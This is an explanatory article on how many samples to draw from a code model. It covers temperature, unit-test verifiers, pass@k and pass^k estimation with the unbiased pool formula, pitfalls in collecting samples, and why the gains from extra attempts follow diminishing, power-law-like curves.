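# How many samples to draw from a code model: gains in success rate against generation cost

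## Why a code model is sampled more than once

A code model is a language model that people use to write and repair computer programs. It answers a request, such as a description of a function, by continuing the text one small piece at a time. Chance affects each piece, so the same request can produce a working program one time and a broken one the next. Developers and researchers therefore often send the request several times. Each complete output is a sample, also called a candidate or an attempt.

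Sampling a code model more than once raises the chance that at least one answer works. Each extra sample takes more time and money, and someone then has to find a working answer. How many samples to draw depends on what they are for.

### How a model draws text at random

The small pieces, called tokens, are roughly four characters each. At every step, the model computes a score for each token in its vocabulary. The software converts the scores into probabilities, draws one token according to those probabilities and appends it to the text. The next step starts from the longer text.

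Temperature is a number that controls how much room chance has. The software divides every score by it before converting scores into probabilities. As *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (2026) sets it out, a token $t$ with score $z(t)$ has, at temperature $T$, the probability

$$P_T(t) = \frac{\exp(z(t)/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z(t_j)/T)}$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. A low temperature widens the gap between likely and unlikely tokens, and a high one narrows it.

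A model writing a Python function to add up the whole numbers from 1 to n might get as far as `for i in range(1, n`. Python's `range` stops one short of its end value, so the correct continuation is ` + 1`. If the plus sign has a score of 2, a closing bracket 1 and a comma 0, and all other tokens are ignored, the model samples the plus sign 67% of the time at temperature 1, 87% at temperature 0.5 and 51% at temperature 2. If it samples the bracket instead, the program runs without an error message but leaves out the last number.

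A program contains many points where the model can make a mistake. If ten of them each came out right 95% of the time, independently, the program would be right about 60% of the time. In practice, a different choice at one of these points does not always make the program wrong, because most tasks have many correct solutions. Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Pass@k* that two outputs for one request may differ only in a variable name or may use entirely different algorithms.

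Many services offer a second setting, top-p, which excludes unlikely tokens before the draw. According to Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters*, the software keeps tokens, starting with the most probable, until their probabilities add up to the chosen value, and ignores the rest. With top-p at 0.9 and temperature at 1, the comma in the example above could not be drawn.

At temperature 0 the software always picks the token with the highest score. Jiang and colleagues call the output at this setting deterministic, which is true in theory but usually not in practice. Horace He and colleagues sent one open model the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts (*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025). All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after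 which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

The outputs can differ because computers round when they add numbers, so a sum depends slightly on the order of the additions. A server handles many users' requests together in batches, and the batch size affects that order. Occasionally, one of these tiny differences changes which token scores highest. The differences look random to users because they cannot see how busy the server is. When the Thinking Machines team rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer mattered, all 1,000 texts were identical.

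With code, too, *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation* (2023) found that temperature 0 made ChatGPT's programs more alike but not identical. Users cannot set the temperature on some current models. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must leave the setting out of any request that uses reasoning, and reasoning cannot be switched off in GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) warn that requests to Claude Haiku 5.5 that set a temperature can fail with an error. Users can draw several samples from these models by sending the same request repeatedly.

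### Unit tests as the judge

Unit tests are the usual way to decide which of the sampled programs work. A unit test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the known right answer. For the adding function, one test might check that an input of 4 returns 10. The faulty version with the early bracket returns 6 and fails.

Earlier evaluations often measured how closely a program's text resembled a reference solution. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) argued against this in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, because many differently written programs can do the same job. They found that incorrect programs often resembled the reference more closely than correct ones did. They therefore wrote 164 small programming problems by hand, with an average of 7.7 tests each, and counted a sample as correct only if it passed every test for its problem. They also chose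 this method because human developers use tests to judge code.

A test suite is one kind of verifier, meaning any check that accepts or rejects a candidate. Verifiers can be wrong. A suite that tested the adding function only on the input 0 would accept the faulty version, because both versions return 0 for that input. A wrong candidate that the verifier accepts is called a false positive. A verifier can also reject a correct candidate. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes tasks that ask for a script without naming a file path, while the tests look for it at one particular path, so a correct script saved elsewhere fails.

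Tests cannot check some qualities of code. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) sets tasks in which a model must reorganise existing code without changing its behaviour. Tests can confirm that the behaviour is unchanged but not that the model removed the old duplicates, so a second language model also grades each item on a written checklist yes or no.

### One function, or one whole run of an agent

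In Chen and colleagues' problems, each attempt was a single reply. The model received the opening line of a function and a description of what the function should do, and wrote the rest. The software cut off the output as soon as the model began another function or class.

An agent, by contrast, is a model inside a harness, the software that lets the model read files, run commands and submit a patch (a set of edits to the code). Given a bug report, the agent reads parts of the repository, forms a plan, edits files, runs the tests and revises based on the output, perhaps over dozens of steps. In SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real bug reports from Python projects, a patch passes only if it makes the failing tests succeed and breaks none of the others.

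For an agent, one sample is one whole run from the task statement to the final patch. An agent that writes a bad fix, sees a test fail and corrects itself has still made one attempt. Every step involves chance, and an early mistake can ruin the rest of the run. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports that scores varied across ten runs of each agent configuration with identical settings, even at temperature 0. Computing resources and time limits also matter, and Anthropic points out in an engineering article that agents with different ones are not taking the same test.

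### Pass@1 and pass@k on a small example

A model's chance of success varies by task. Chen and colleagues measured this chance on three of their problems for a version of Codex, an early code model from OpenAI. A single sample succeeded with probability 0.9 for adding one to every number in a list, 0.17 for summing the odd numbers at even positions, and 0.005 for undoing a function that rotates characters in groups of three. If attempts are independent, the first success takes on average about one attempt for the first task, six for the second and two hundred for the third.

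Two averages describe a whole set of tasks. Pass@1 is the average probability that a single attempt solves a task. Pass@k is the average probability that at least one of k attempts solves it, and another word for it is coverage. Suppose a researcher draws five attempts on each of four tasks:

| Task | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 | Attempt 4 | Attempt 5 | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
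| A | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass | 5 of 5 |
| B | fail | pass | pass | fail | pass | 3 of 5 |
| C | fail | pass | fail | fail | fail | 1 of 5 |
| D | fail | fail | fail | fail | fail | 0 of 5 |

The success rates of the four tasks are 100%, 60%, 20% and 0%, which gives an average of 45% as the estimate of pass@1. Three of the four tasks have at least one success, so the estimate of pass@5 is 75%. Chen and colleagues also gave a formula for estimating pass@k for every k below the number of attempts drawn. Task D is worth checking for errors before its failures are attributed to the model, because in Anthropic's experience a task that a leading model fails on every one of many trials is most often broken.

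An attempt here means a complete solution. Jiang and colleagues warn against counting unit tests as attempts. In their constructed example, one submission passes 4 of its 10 tests and another passes 2 of 5. Counting each test as an attempt gives pass@5 scores of 0.976 and 1.000, although neither submission solves its task.

### Three purposes, three numbers

People draw several samples for three purposes, and the table yields a different number for each.

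One reason to sample a code model more than once is to find out what it can solve. Pass@5, which is 75% here, counts a problem as solved if any of the five samples is correct, regardless of how a user would identify the correct one. This measure suits a researcher who wants to know whether a problem is within a model's abilities at all, and a user who has a trustworthy verifier and needs only one working solution.

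Another reason to draw several samples is to deliver one better answer, which requires choosing among them. Chen and colleagues give the example of an autocomplete tool, which has no unit tests for the code the user is about to write and should show only one suggestion. A selector is any procedure that picks one candidate from several without seeing the benchmark's hidden tests. Suppose a selector runs all five programs on its own inputs and delivers one from the largest group whose outputs match. On task A, every candidate works. On task B, the three working programs agree and form the largest group. On task C, only one program works, and if the four faulty ones share the same bug, the selector delivers one of those. On task D, no candidate works. The selector therefore delivers a working program on two of the four tasks, or 50%.

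Picking a candidate at random would give 45% on average, the same as pass@1. A perfect selector would find a working candidate whenever one exists and reach 75%, the oracle score, which always equals pass@k. Reporting that score as the quality of the answers users receive assumes that selection never fails. Jiang and colleagues doubt that selection happens at all with agents, because an engineer runs a coding agent once and needs that run to work. Their objection is strongest when a run is expensive and its result is hard to check. Anthropic is less strict, advising that first-try success is usually what matters in coding but that many proposals are acceptable when one working solution is enough.

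The remaining reason to sample more than once is to measure a model's average score more precisely. Each column of the table is one complete run of the evaluation, and the five runs score 25%, 75%, 50%, 25% and 50%. Two teams that each ran the evaluation once could report 25% and 75% for the same model. Averaging all twenty attempts gives 45%, an estimate of how often a single attempt works. Repeating the evaluation makes this estimate steadier but doesn't improve the model's answers.

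The same attempts can also measure consistency through pass^k, the average probability that all k attempts at a task succeed. In the table, all five attempts succeed only on task A, so the estimate of pass^5 is 25%. This is also the lowest score any selector could get on these candidates, because only task A has no wrong answer to pick. Anthropic calculates that an agent that succeeds on 75% of its attempts at a task succeeds three times in a row only about 42% of the time. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on analytical work, derives both pass@3 and pass^3 from the same three attempts, and Raghavendra and colleagues report pass^3 alongside pass@1 averaged over three trials.

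The right number of samples depends on their purpose. With a sixth attempt on every task, the reach score could rise to 100% if task D finally succeeded, and it could not fall, so a reach score means little without its k. The delivered score could rise or fall, since another failure on task B would leave three working programs against three faulty ones. The average would land between 38% and 54%, with no tendency to rise, and a researcher estimating it should stop adding runs once the estimate is steady enough for the comparison at hand.

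The best sampling settings, as well as the number of samples, can depend on the purpose. For one small model, Chen and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.2 worked best when a single sample had to succeed, and 0.8 worked best when only one of a hundred had to, because a higher temperature produces more varied attempts.

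## Estimating success within k attempts from a pool of samples

The pass@5 score of 75% in the four-task table came from counting the tasks with at least one success. That method gives a score for only one k, and each task contributes only a 0 or a 1. Researchers usually draw a larger set of samples for each task, called the pool, and use it to estimate pass@k for every k up to the pool's size.

### The formula

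Draw n samples for each task and count the c samples that pass. For each task, compute

$$1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

and then average the results over all tasks. The symbol $\binom{n}{k}$ stands for the number of different groups of k items that one can pick from n. The fraction is the share of groups that contain only failures, so the whole expression is the share that contain at least one success.

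Suppose 3 of 10 samples pass and k is 5. There are 252 ways to choose five of the ten samples, and 21 of them include only failures. The other 231 include at least one passing sample, so the estimated probability of success within five attempts is 231/252, or about 0.917.

The four-task table has five samples per task, so we can also calculate pass@2, pass@3 and pass@4 from it. At k = 2, the formula gives 1 for task A, 0.9 for B, 0.4 for C and 0 for D, an average of 57.5%. Pass@3 is 65% and pass@4 is 70%. The scores have to be calculated for each task before they are averaged. If every task had the overall single-attempt rate of 45%, five attempts would succeed about 95% of the time. This is far above the 75% in the table because the real tasks' success rates differ so much.

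Researchers scored systems by what they solved within a limited number of tries before the formula existed. *SPoC* (Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that translated pseudocode, a line-by-line description in plain English, into C++. The system tried combinations of candidate lines, starting with the most probable. The paper reports the share of programs solved within B trials, where each trial was one compilation and a run on the public tests. The system solved 44.7% within 100 trials. Chen and colleagues credited this team with pass@k, applied the measure to samples drawn at random from a model, and added the pool and the formula to make the score less noisy.

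The group counts become enormous for large pools. With 2,000 samples and k = 1,000, the number of groups has about 600 digits, too many for a computer's ordinary number format. The ratio is easy to compute one factor at a time:

```python
def pass_at_k(n, c, k):
    all_fail = 1.0
    for i in range(k):
        all_fail *= (n - c - i) / (n - i)
    return 1 - all_fail
```

The loop draws k samples from the pool without replacement and multiplies the chances that each is a failure. In the example this is 7/10 × 6/9 × 5/8 × 4/7 × 3/6, or 1/12. If fewer than k samples failed, one factor is zero and the function correctly returns 1, because every group of k then contains a success. The function in *HLS-Eval* (2025), a benchmark for hardware design, gets the same answer from c factors instead of k, which is faster for tasks with few successes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds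 logarithms, which also avoids the huge numbers.

### Why the shortcut comes out too low

Treating c/n as the task's true success rate and computing $1-(1-c/n)^k$ gives an estimate that is too low on average. With 3 successes in 10 samples and k = 5, it gives 1 − 0.7⁵, or 0.832, compared with 0.917 from the unbiased estimator $1-\binom{n-c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$.

Suppose a task has a true success rate of one half, so that pass@2 is 0.75, and a researcher draws two samples. Neither passes a quarter of the time, one passes half the time, and both pass a quarter of the time. The shortcut of substituting the observed pass rate for p in 1 − (1 − p)^k gives 0, 0.75 and 1 in these cases, which averages 0.625. The average is too low because pass@k flattens as the single-attempt rate rises, so an unlucky pool lowers the estimate by 0.75 while a lucky one raises it by only 0.25. The pool formula, 1 − C(n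 − c, k)/C(n, k) for c passes among n samples, gives 0, 1 and 1, which averages 0.75.

Chen and colleagues describe the shortcut as drawing k samples from the pool with replacement, so the same sample can turn up twice and add nothing. They found that the resulting underestimate does not fully disappear even when n is more than five times k. Because it shrinks as n grows, a team that draws more samples reports a better score for the same model. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, still cite this underestimate as the reason for using the pool formula. The error is small when the pool is much larger than k. In a worked example with 50 passes in 200 samples, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives pass@10 as about 0.94. This is the shortcut's value (0.944), while the formula gives 0.948.

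The pool formula is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over many repetitions. Any group of k samples is k independent attempts, so if the task's true success rate is p, they all fail with probability $(1-p)^k$. The formula averages over all such groups, and averaging leaves the expected value unchanged. The groups overlap, which affects how noisy the estimate is but not its expected value. Chen and colleagues prove the same result by summing over every possible value of c. Factoring out $(1-p)^k$ leaves the probabilities of every possible number of successes in n − k attempts, which add up to 1.

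### How large the pool must be

An unbiased estimate can still be far off in any one case, and the worst case is a pool no larger than k. Take a task that a model solves on 10% of attempts, which makes the true pass@10 about 0.65. The formula implies the following spread in the estimate for that single task:

| Samples in the pool | Standard deviation of the pass@10 estimate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.48 |
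| 20 | 0.29 |
| 50 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 0.12 |
| 200 | 0.08 |

With ten samples, the estimate is 1 if any sample passes and 0 otherwise. Averaging over many tasks reduces the noise. On a benchmark of 164 tasks like this one, the standard deviation of the overall score would be about 3.7 percentage points with ten samples per task and about 0.6 with two hundred.

The estimate can be unreliable for a task with exactly one success. The formula reduces to k/n, which rises linearly to 1 at k = n. Task C in the four-task table passed once in five attempts, so its estimated pass@5 is 100%. If its true success rate per attempt were 20%, its true pass@5 would be 67%.

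Chen and colleagues drew 200 samples per task and reported k only up to 100. Hassid, Remez and colleagues (2024), in *The Larger the Better?*, also reported k only up to half the pool size. They compared small and large models on equal computing budgets, which allow small models far more attempts, so their pools for short functions ranged from 200 samples for a model with 70 billion parameters to 2,000 for the smallest models. *PythonSaga* (2024) notes that practice varies. The team behind the code model StarCoder drew 200 samples from open models but 20 from paid models accessed through an API. Since the formula is unbiased, scores from pools of different sizes are comparable on average, but smaller pools give noisier scores. Agent runs are slower and cost more, so their pools are smaller still. Jiang and colleagues estimated pass@5 from eight runs per task, where a single success gives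 a score of 0.625.

A pool of n samples cannot give an unbiased estimate of pass@k when k is greater than n. The expected value of any estimate computed from c, the number of correct samples, is a polynomial in p of degree at most n, while pass@k is a polynomial of degree k. Estimating pass@k for k above n requires an assumption about how success rates are spread across tasks, which determines the shape of the pass@k curve.

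A task with no successes in the pool gets an estimate of 0 at every k, but it may still be solvable. Chen and colleagues' hardest example had a success rate of 0.005, and a pool of 200 samples would contain no successes about 37% of the time. Zero successes in 200 samples are compatible, at the 95% level, with a true rate of up to about 1.5%. At that rate, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed 78% of the time.

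### The best temperature depends on k

A pass@k score depends on the sampling settings that produced the pool. Chen and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.2 worked best for one sample and 0.8 for one hundred. Their model had 679 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and these temperatures do not carry over to other models. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) tested twelve temperatures from 0.6 to 3.0 on a stricter version of the same benchmark. The starting model's pass@100 peaked at 0.910 at a temperature of 2.6 and then fell. Above that temperature, the model gives too much probability to tokens that make no sense in context.

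Later work supports the dependence on k. In *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026) tested four open models on programming, mathematics and social-reasoning questions, drawing about 1,500 samples per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. For almost every question, the model either solved it at temperature 0 and became less reliable as temperature rose, or failed at 0, improved up to a single best temperature and then declined.

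Orly and colleagues then asked which questions matter when choosing a temperature for a given k. They define a question's hardness as the number of attempts needed for a 63% chance of success. Questions with hardness far below k succeed at almost any temperature and those far above k fail at almost any, so the choice depends on questions with hardness near k. By their formula, at k = 10 these are roughly the questions that need between 3 and 60 attempts. A developer therefore needs to know how many attempts are available but not exactly how hard the tasks are. When they distorted the mix of difficulties in the data used for tuning, even severe distortions usually lowered the score by less than a tenth.

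Mixing several temperatures within one pool may also help. Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025), in *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, found that different temperatures solved different hard questions. On LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming-contest problems, the 8-billion-parameter version of the open model Qwen3 solved 32.6% with 1,024 samples at temperature 0.6, and 40.0% with 1,024 samples at each of twelve temperatures plus one at temperature 0. The mixture had twelve times as many samples, so some of the gain could come from the extra samples. They checked this with a smaller Qwen3 model on a set of mathematics problems, where 13,312 samples at one temperature solved nothing that 1,024 had not, after excluding correct answers reached by guessing. Their case study is weaker evidence. The model solved one problem in 2 of 1,024 samples at temperature 0.7 and in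 none at 0.9, but a problem with a success rate of 2 in 1,024 would go unsolved in 1,024 samples about one time in seven by chance.

Orly and colleagues found a smaller benefit from mixing temperatures. Their best mixture beat each fixed temperature by about 10% at some value of k, but most of that advantage disappeared once they tuned a single temperature to k. An even spread over all temperatures did slightly worse than the tuned single temperature, so it is a reasonable choice when tuning is impractical.

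For reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, high temperatures look less useful. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) compares temperatures of 1.3 and 1.6 with a method that varies only the opening token of the reasoning. The high temperatures did noticeably worse at pass@1 and at small k, and only occasionally caught up at k = 64. Turning reasoning on or off can also move pass@1 and pass@k in different directions, as happened in 23 of the comparisons in *Evaluating Multiple LLM Generations with Validated Task Coverage* (2026), whose tasks include repairing code repositories.

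Agents seem to gain little from heat. Mistral AI and All Hands AI (2025), in *Devstral*, ran a small coding agent on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified:

| Temperature | Pass@1 | Pass@2 | Pass@3 | Pass@4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 43.2% | 54.6% | 58.8% | 62.0% |
| 0.4 | 42.4% | 52.2% | 59.6% | 62.2% |
| 0.7 | 43.2% | 52.2% | 55.4% | 59.4% |
| 1.0 | 43.6% | 52.0% | 57.6% | 60.4% |

The developers expected higher temperatures to overtake lower ones as k grew, as happens with contest problems, and called the result counter-intuitive. The largest gap at pass@4 is 14 tasks, which could easily be chance, so the table is poor evidence that low temperatures are better. It does show that a temperature of 0.1 leaves plenty of variety for repeated attempts to help, likely because an agent's run has many steps and chance enters at each one.

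Often the user cannot choose the temperature. The OpenAI and Anthropic models that refuse the setting return an error, and Moonshot's documentation for Kimi lists a model whose temperature, top-p and number of answers per request are all fixed. According to OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, a temperature sent to Claude Opus 4.7 is ignored rather than rejected. A researcher who compared five temperatures through OpenRouter would get five nearly identical curves and might conclude that temperature has no effect on the model. For models with fixed settings, a pass@k score describes the provider's settings, and repeated requests are the only way to build the pool.

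### Faults in collecting the samples

The formula assumes that the n attempts in the pool are independent and equally likely to succeed, but it returns a plausible number even when they aren't.

Caching can easily invalidate the pass@k estimate. Some evaluation software saves money by storing each reply and returning the stored copy when the same request comes again, so ten requests yield one sample copied ten times. If the model solves a task on 30% of attempts, such a pool contains ten successes 30% of the time and none otherwise, so the estimate of pass@5 averages 30% instead of the true 83%. A pass@k curve that is completely flat in k is a sign of this problem. Using the same random seed for every request can have the same effect. Prefix caching, which the Devstral team left on, is harmless because it reuses only the computation on the shared prompt, and the model still draws a fresh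 answer.

A model may well write the same three-line function twice in independent attempts. Such duplicates should stay in the pool because removing them would change c/n.

Agent attempts can also share state. Jiang and colleagues point out that a run leaves side effects in its environment, which the researcher has to undo before the next run. Otherwise the second attempt starts from files that the first one edited, and may inherit a half-finished fix or a new bug. The Devstral team notes that even file modification times can reach the prompt and change the output. Some methods link attempts on purpose. In *Evaluating Multiple LLM Generations with Validated Task Coverage*, showing the model its earlier outputs consistently reduced coverage on repository repair. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) uses a method that produces all its candidates in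 one joint search, and it acknowledges that the formula may be slightly biased there. With such methods, it is safer to repeat the whole search and treat each search as one attempt.

A researcher who believes that temperature 0 guarantees identical outputs may run each task once and report the result as exact. The Devstral team knew that outputs can still vary, and allowed up to three attempts per task, the first at temperature 0 and the others at 0.1, with later answers preferred. They reran 191 tasks and then 121, and the score rose from 43.0% to 46.8%. They present this as a less compute-intensive substitute for averaging repeated runs. But selective reruns tend to raise a score, unlike averaging, so the result is neither pass@1, which was about 43%, nor pass@3, which was about 59% at temperature 0.1.

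Leaving timed-out runs out of the count inflates the estimated success rate. Suppose that of ten runs three pass, four fail and three hit the time limit. Counting the timeouts as failures gives a pass@1 of 30% and a pass@5 of 92%. Dropping them leaves three passes in seven runs, which gives 43% and 100%. Hard tasks tend to run longest, so the error is largest on the tasks where the model is weakest. The score also depends on the time or step limit. The Devstral agent solved 36.8% of tasks with a limit of 30 steps and 46.8% with 50, and raising the limit to 100 added nothing. A run that exhausts the agent's own limit should count as a failure. If a server crashes, a fresh run can fairly replace the lost one, provided the replacement rule was set before anyone saw the results.

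Discarding unfinished outputs is reasonable when the aim is to choose an answer, because a user can see that a program is cut off. Hassid and colleagues did this when they tested ways of ranking candidates. The discarded outputs still cost money to generate, so a fair count of k includes them.

The researcher has to fix the number of samples, n, before sampling starts. Stopping at the first success saves money when the aim is a working program, but it biases the estimated success rate upward. For a task with a true success rate of 20%, dividing one success by the number of attempts it took gives an average estimate of 40%.

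## Why each extra sample adds less

Suppose a model solves a task with probability p on every attempt. Attempt number k + 1 changes the outcome only if the first k attempts all failed, which happens with probability $(1-p)^k$. It therefore adds

$$p(1-p)^k$$

to the chance of having at least one working program. At p = 0.3, the first attempt adds 30 percentage points, the second 21, the third 14.7 and the fourth 10.3. Each gain is 70% of the one before. The fourth attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, but about two times in three a working program already exists.

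How quickly the gain shrinks depends on p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. At p = 0.9, the second attempt adds 9 points and the third only 0.9. At p = 0.01, the first attempt adds 1 point, and the gain takes another 69 attempts to halve. Attempt k + 1 adds the most on tasks with p = 1/(k + 1), so the tenth attempt helps most on tasks that the model solves one time in ten, where it adds only 3.9 points.

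### Easy tasks drop out first

A benchmark mixes tasks of very different difficulty. Take 100 tasks, of which 40 are easy (p = 0.9), 30 are middling (p = 0.2) and 30 are nearly impossible (p = 0.01). The formula gives the expected number of solved tasks in each group:

| Attempts per task | Easy (40 tasks) | Middling (30 tasks) | Nearly impossible (30 tasks) | Pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.0 | 6.0 | 0.3 | 42% |
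| 5 | 40.0 | 20.2 | 1.5 | 62% |
| 10 | 40.0 | 26.8 | 2.9 | 70% |
| 100 | 40.0 | 30.0 | 19.0 | 89% |

If all 100 tasks had the average success rate of 0.423, pass@1 would be the same but pass@5 would be 94%. For a given pass@1, any spread in difficulty across tasks reduces the gain from repeated attempts.

Each extra attempt adds less because the model tends to solve the easier tasks first, which leaves a harder set for the next attempt. After one attempt, about 58 tasks remain unsolved, and the next attempt solves 15% of them. After five attempts, 38 remain and the next attempt solves 6%. After twenty, 25 remain and the next attempt solves 1.3%. From the sixteenth attempt on, more of the new solutions come from nearly impossible tasks than from middling ones. The nearly impossible tasks add about one solution for every four attempts at the whole benchmark.

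### How geometric gains add up to a power law

Real benchmarks have more than three levels of difficulty, and may include tasks that a model solves once in a thousand attempts or once in a million. Suppose that the success rates in a very large benchmark cover the range from 0 to 1 evenly. The share of tasks still unsolved after k attempts is then

$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^k \, dp = \frac{1}{k+1}$$

Half the tasks remain unsolved after one attempt, a tenth after nine and a hundredth after 99. The chance that all k attempts fail shrinks geometrically on each task, but the unsolved share of the benchmark shrinks only roughly as 1/k. A quantity that changes in proportion to a fixed power of k, such as 1/k or 1/√k, follows a power law.

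After k attempts, the model has probably solved the tasks whose per-attempt success probability p is well above 1/k, and probably not those with p well below it. The unsolved share is therefore roughly the share of tasks with p below 1/k. Making ten times as many attempts lowers this threshold by a factor of ten, and the gain depends on how many tasks have p between the old and new thresholds.

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, found slow curves of this kind when they drew up to 10,000 samples per problem from models that are now several generations old. They fitted

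$$c \approx \exp(a k^b)$$

where c is coverage and a and b are constants, both negative when coverage climbs towards 100%. Taking logarithms shows that −log c then follows a power law. For coverage near 100%, −log c is almost the same as the unsolved share. At 95% coverage, for example, it is 0.051.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) asked how a power law could arise when each problem should follow a geometric curve, in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* They examined Brown and colleagues' samples from the Pythia family of models on 128 mathematics problems. They found that −log(pass@k) fell geometrically for each problem but as a power law when pass@k was averaged over all problems.

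Their theorem links the two through the density f(p) of success rates, which describes how common tasks with each success rate are. If, for p close to zero,

$$f(p) \approx C\,p^{\,b-1}$$

for some positive constants C and b, then for large k

$$-\log(\text{pass@}k) \approx C\,\Gamma(b)\,k^{-b}$$

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions and contributes only a constant. The number of very hard tasks, those with p near 0, determines how fast the benchmark's score approaches 100%. The distribution of the easy tasks does not affect the exponent. Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse. Under mild conditions, a benchmark whose score follows this power law must have success rates that pile up near zero in this way.

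If success rates are spread evenly across tasks, b = 1, and halving the unsolved share takes twice as many attempts. When b is below 1, more tasks have success rates near zero, so the unsolved share falls more slowly. Halving it takes four times as many attempts at b = 0.5 and about seven times as many at b = 0.35.

An exponent of about 0.35 is what Levi (2024), in *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws*, found by fitting some of the same mathematics results. Levi assumed that the failure rates follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. For large k this gives

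$$\text{pass@}k \approx A\left(1 - \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\alpha)}\,k^{-\beta}\right)$$

The exponent β corresponds to b in the theorem. The factor A is a ceiling, which the published version of Levi's paper (2025) defines as the share of tasks within the model's capacity. The model always fails on tasks outside that capacity.

Training can change the exponent. In *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail*, Levi (2026) analysed a simplified setting in which a linear model learns from noisy examples. More training data made the pass@k curve steeper, up to a limit set by the difficulty of the tasks. Beyond that limit, extra attempts were a better use of compute than more training. Levi checked this in simulations and on two small real datasets, one of image labels and one of school mathematics. It is unknown whether large code models reach the limit at a similar point.

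### Where the power law stops working

The theorem holds for large k, so it usually doesn't apply to a developer who draws three or five samples. In the 100-task example, most of the gain up to ten attempts comes from tasks of medium difficulty, and the number of nearly impossible tasks has little effect.

The power law also holds only if the benchmark contains ever harder tasks. If no task has a success rate below 5%, the unsolved share shrinks at least as fast as $0.95^k$, which eventually falls faster than any power law. Schaeffer and colleagues derived a formula for a case in which success rates have a lower limit, and the decline was geometric. The 100-task example has a lower limit too. Beyond about twenty attempts, almost all its unsolved tasks have p = 0.01, and their number falls by 1% with every further attempt. Any real benchmark has a finite number of tasks, so the success rate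 of its hardest solvable task must eventually determine the decline in the same way. A power law can therefore fit only a limited range of k.

Some measured curves do not fit even there. Brown and colleagues report that Llama-3-8B-Instruct's results clearly departed from the fitted curve on MiniF2F-MATH, a set of math problems for which the model writes computer-checked proofs.

These limits matter for forecasting pass@k beyond the size of the pool, because the forecast depends on the tasks with no successes so far, whose true success rates are unknown. Schaeffer and colleagues fit a whole distribution of success rates to the pool, using the number of tasks with no successes to help determine its shape near zero, and calculate pass@k from that distribution. In tests on artificial data, their method estimated the exponent with about a tenth of the relative error of fitting a straight line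 to the logarithms, or needed 100 to 10,000 times fewer samples for the same accuracy. They generated that data from a known power law, which is a favourable test. The fitted distribution also excludes tasks with a success rate of exactly zero, so its forecasts always approach 100% as k grows.

One suggested explanation for the power laws in published results is that benchmark designers deliberately choose problems with a range of difficulty. Another is that researchers pay more attention to tidy patterns. Neither gives much reason to expect the same curve from a company's own backlog of bugs.

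### Attempts that repeat the same idea

Levi also fitted the mathematics curves without assuming that tasks differ in difficulty. In this version, every task has the same success rate but the attempts overlap, so k attempts are worth fewer than k independent ones. The effective number is

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} i^{-\kappa}$$

with κ between 0.62 and 0.80 in the fits. At κ = 0.7, a hundred attempts are worth between ten and eleven independent ones.

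Both versions match the measured curves well, so we can't tell from the shape of a pass@k curve whether the tasks differ in difficulty or the attempts overlap. The ceiling A is between 93% and 100% in Levi's three fits with mixed difficulty, and between 80% and 95% in the three with overlapping attempts. Separate requests to the same model are independent draws, and Levi presents the overlapping version only as an effective description of the data.

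Independent attempts at one task can be very similar because a model tends to favour certain approaches. Some tasks have success rates close to zero partly because the model's favoured approach to them is wrong. If a task has one right approach, a model that chooses it 2% of the time has a pass@10 of 18%, while a model that chooses it 20% of the time has a pass@10 of 89%.

An experiment in *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* supports this account. The researchers chose 75 programming-contest problems that GPT-4o-mini solved sometimes but not always. They had the model write five short solution ideas for each problem, then 25 programs for each idea. The success rate for a given idea tended towards either 0% or 100%, so most of the variation in success came from the choice of idea. In a separate test, describing a correct solution to the model in about ten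 tokens significantly raised its success rate.

*SWE-Trail* contains a detailed record of how repeated attempts by an agent overlap. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran the model GLM-5.1 five times on each of 300 issues from real code repositories, without letting any attempt see the others. They then calculated how many issues k attempts would solve, using the pool formula:

| Attempts per issue | Expected issues solved | Marginal gain |
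|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.4 | 58.4 |
| 2 | 71.5 | 13.1 |
| 3 | 79.5 | 8.0 |
| 4 | 84.6 | 5.1 |
| 5 | 88.0 | 3.4 |

The model solved 37 issues on all five attempts, 51 on some of them and 212 on none. The 51 mixed issues account for the whole rise from 58.4 solved issues with one attempt to 88.0 with five. The second extra attempt added 61% as much as the first, the third 64% as much as the second, and the fourth 67% as much as the third. Varying difficulty among the issues produces this slowing decline. If every issue had the same success rate, each gain would be a constant fraction of the one before.

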